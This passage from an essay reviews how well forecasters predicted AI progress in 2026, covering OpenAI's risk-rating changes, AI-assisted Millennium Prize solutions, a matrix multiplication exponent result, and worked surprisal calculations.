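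The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. Respondents gave a 60% chance to a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both happened. They gave only 30% to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, which also happened. A model would get the high rating if it could either invent a truly new kind of threat or give much useful help to people with only basic training. Many respondents doubted that models could do either. Epoch AI thinks they were right about new threats, but they were wrong about help for people with basic training.

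About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained it between 70% and 87% of the time, so they were well calibrated on average. The ranges for revenue contained it 58% of the time. Benchmarks have a ceiling and a published history, which may make it easier to judge how uncertain to be.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the small difference in accuracy between the two groups could have been due to chance. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 participants, although her 2020 report had greatly underestimated how quickly training methods would become more efficient. A person can evidently forecast the next year well after misjudging the next decade, and the tournament's results suggest that this is common.

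Most scored forecasts for 2026 concern subjects other than AI. In a tournament from January to April, Metaculus compared 173 AI programs with human professionals on 297 questions about world events in general. The results measure the programs' forecasting ability, so they don't show how well people predict developments in AI.

### The mathematics of 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026 OpenAI published its solution to a second, the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a third, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day.

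A year earlier, experts had thought this unlikely to happen so soon. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assisting in a solution, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

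The first two of those numbers are close to what the historical rate alone would imply. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If solutions arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one between September 2025 and the end of 2027 would be 1 − e^(−0.04 × 2.3), or about 9%, and about 19% by the end of 2030. So the median expert gave AI alone about the same chance as a simple base rate implies for all mathematicians together. One past solution is a weak basis for a rate, but many of the more sceptical experts mentioned it.

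The more confident experts relied on different evidence. Several cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were 12 to 18 months from solving one of the Millennium problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it about 20 months after he spoke. Sceptics mostly ignored or dismissed such company statements. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Sceptics also argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem needs new concepts. A quarter of the experts nevertheless gave AI at least an even chance of solving one by 2030.

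Other forecasts from the time were a little higher. In July 2025 the play-money market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. In November 2025 the median forecast on a Metaculus question by isinlor (2020) was that the next solution, by a human or a machine, would come in September 2031, with a 25% chance of one before October 2028.

Forecasters hardly reacted to the first half of 2026. A 2024 Metaculus question was about when an AI system, operating independently, would solve a Millennium problem or determine that it is undecidable. In August 2025, the median forecast from 18 people was August 2035. By June 2026 the median had moved four months later, to December 2035, and the chance of a solution before 2030 was still about 27%. Three months later, OpenAI announced its solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium problems.

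These forecasts may still score better than they seem to deserve. The Metaculus question requires an AI working independently and a paper in a peer-reviewed journal, but Alpöge guided much of Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Some of LEAP's experts gave low probabilities because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. If a solution counts only after the award, nothing published in September 2026 can count before September 2028, and the correct answer for 2027 will be "no". An expert who gave 2% for that reason may have expected AI to find a proof within months.

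Almost the only surprise about the Riemann hypothesis was its timing. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a statement about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Most mathematicians already believed it, and computers had confirmed trillions of individual cases.

The other famous result of that month concerned multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 steps by the school method, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2, but Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof that it is 2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 2.25 means ten times as many steps as an exponent of 2, ignoring constant factors.

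The probability of a result like this is the probability that the answer is correct multiplied by the probability that, if it is, someone proves it in time. The surprisal of the result is therefore the sum of the surprisals for those two events. Suppose a forecaster was 95% sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true and 90% sure that the exponent was 2, and gave each question a 5% chance of being settled by the end of 2026, whatever its answer.

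| Result | Surprisal about the answer | Surprisal about the timing |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | 0.07 bits | 4.32 bits |
| The exponent is greater than 2 | 3.32 bits | 4.32 bits |

Both results depend on how good AI had become at mathematics, so the forecaster should revise the same belief about AI's speed after each, and count only one error. The error about the exponent is separate because it concerns the mathematics itself, and it would have been just as large if a person had found the proof in 2060.

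The surprisal also depends on how we describe the event. If the same forecaster spread the remaining 10% evenly between 2 and 2.37, an exponent within 0.01 of 9/4 would have a probability of about 0.5% and a surprisal of 7.5 bits instead of 3.32. Most of the extra bits would apply equally to any other value in that range, so they don't indicate a worse mistake. To calculate a surprisal for the real researchers who expected 2, we would need a record of how sure they were.

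The order of the two announcements meant that a correct result could briefly support a wrong belief. In October OpenAI published the faster method, which lowered the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. A researcher who expected the exponent to reach 2 could reasonably have become more confident, since the record had moved far toward that value. The November paper then proved that no method could lower the exponent further.
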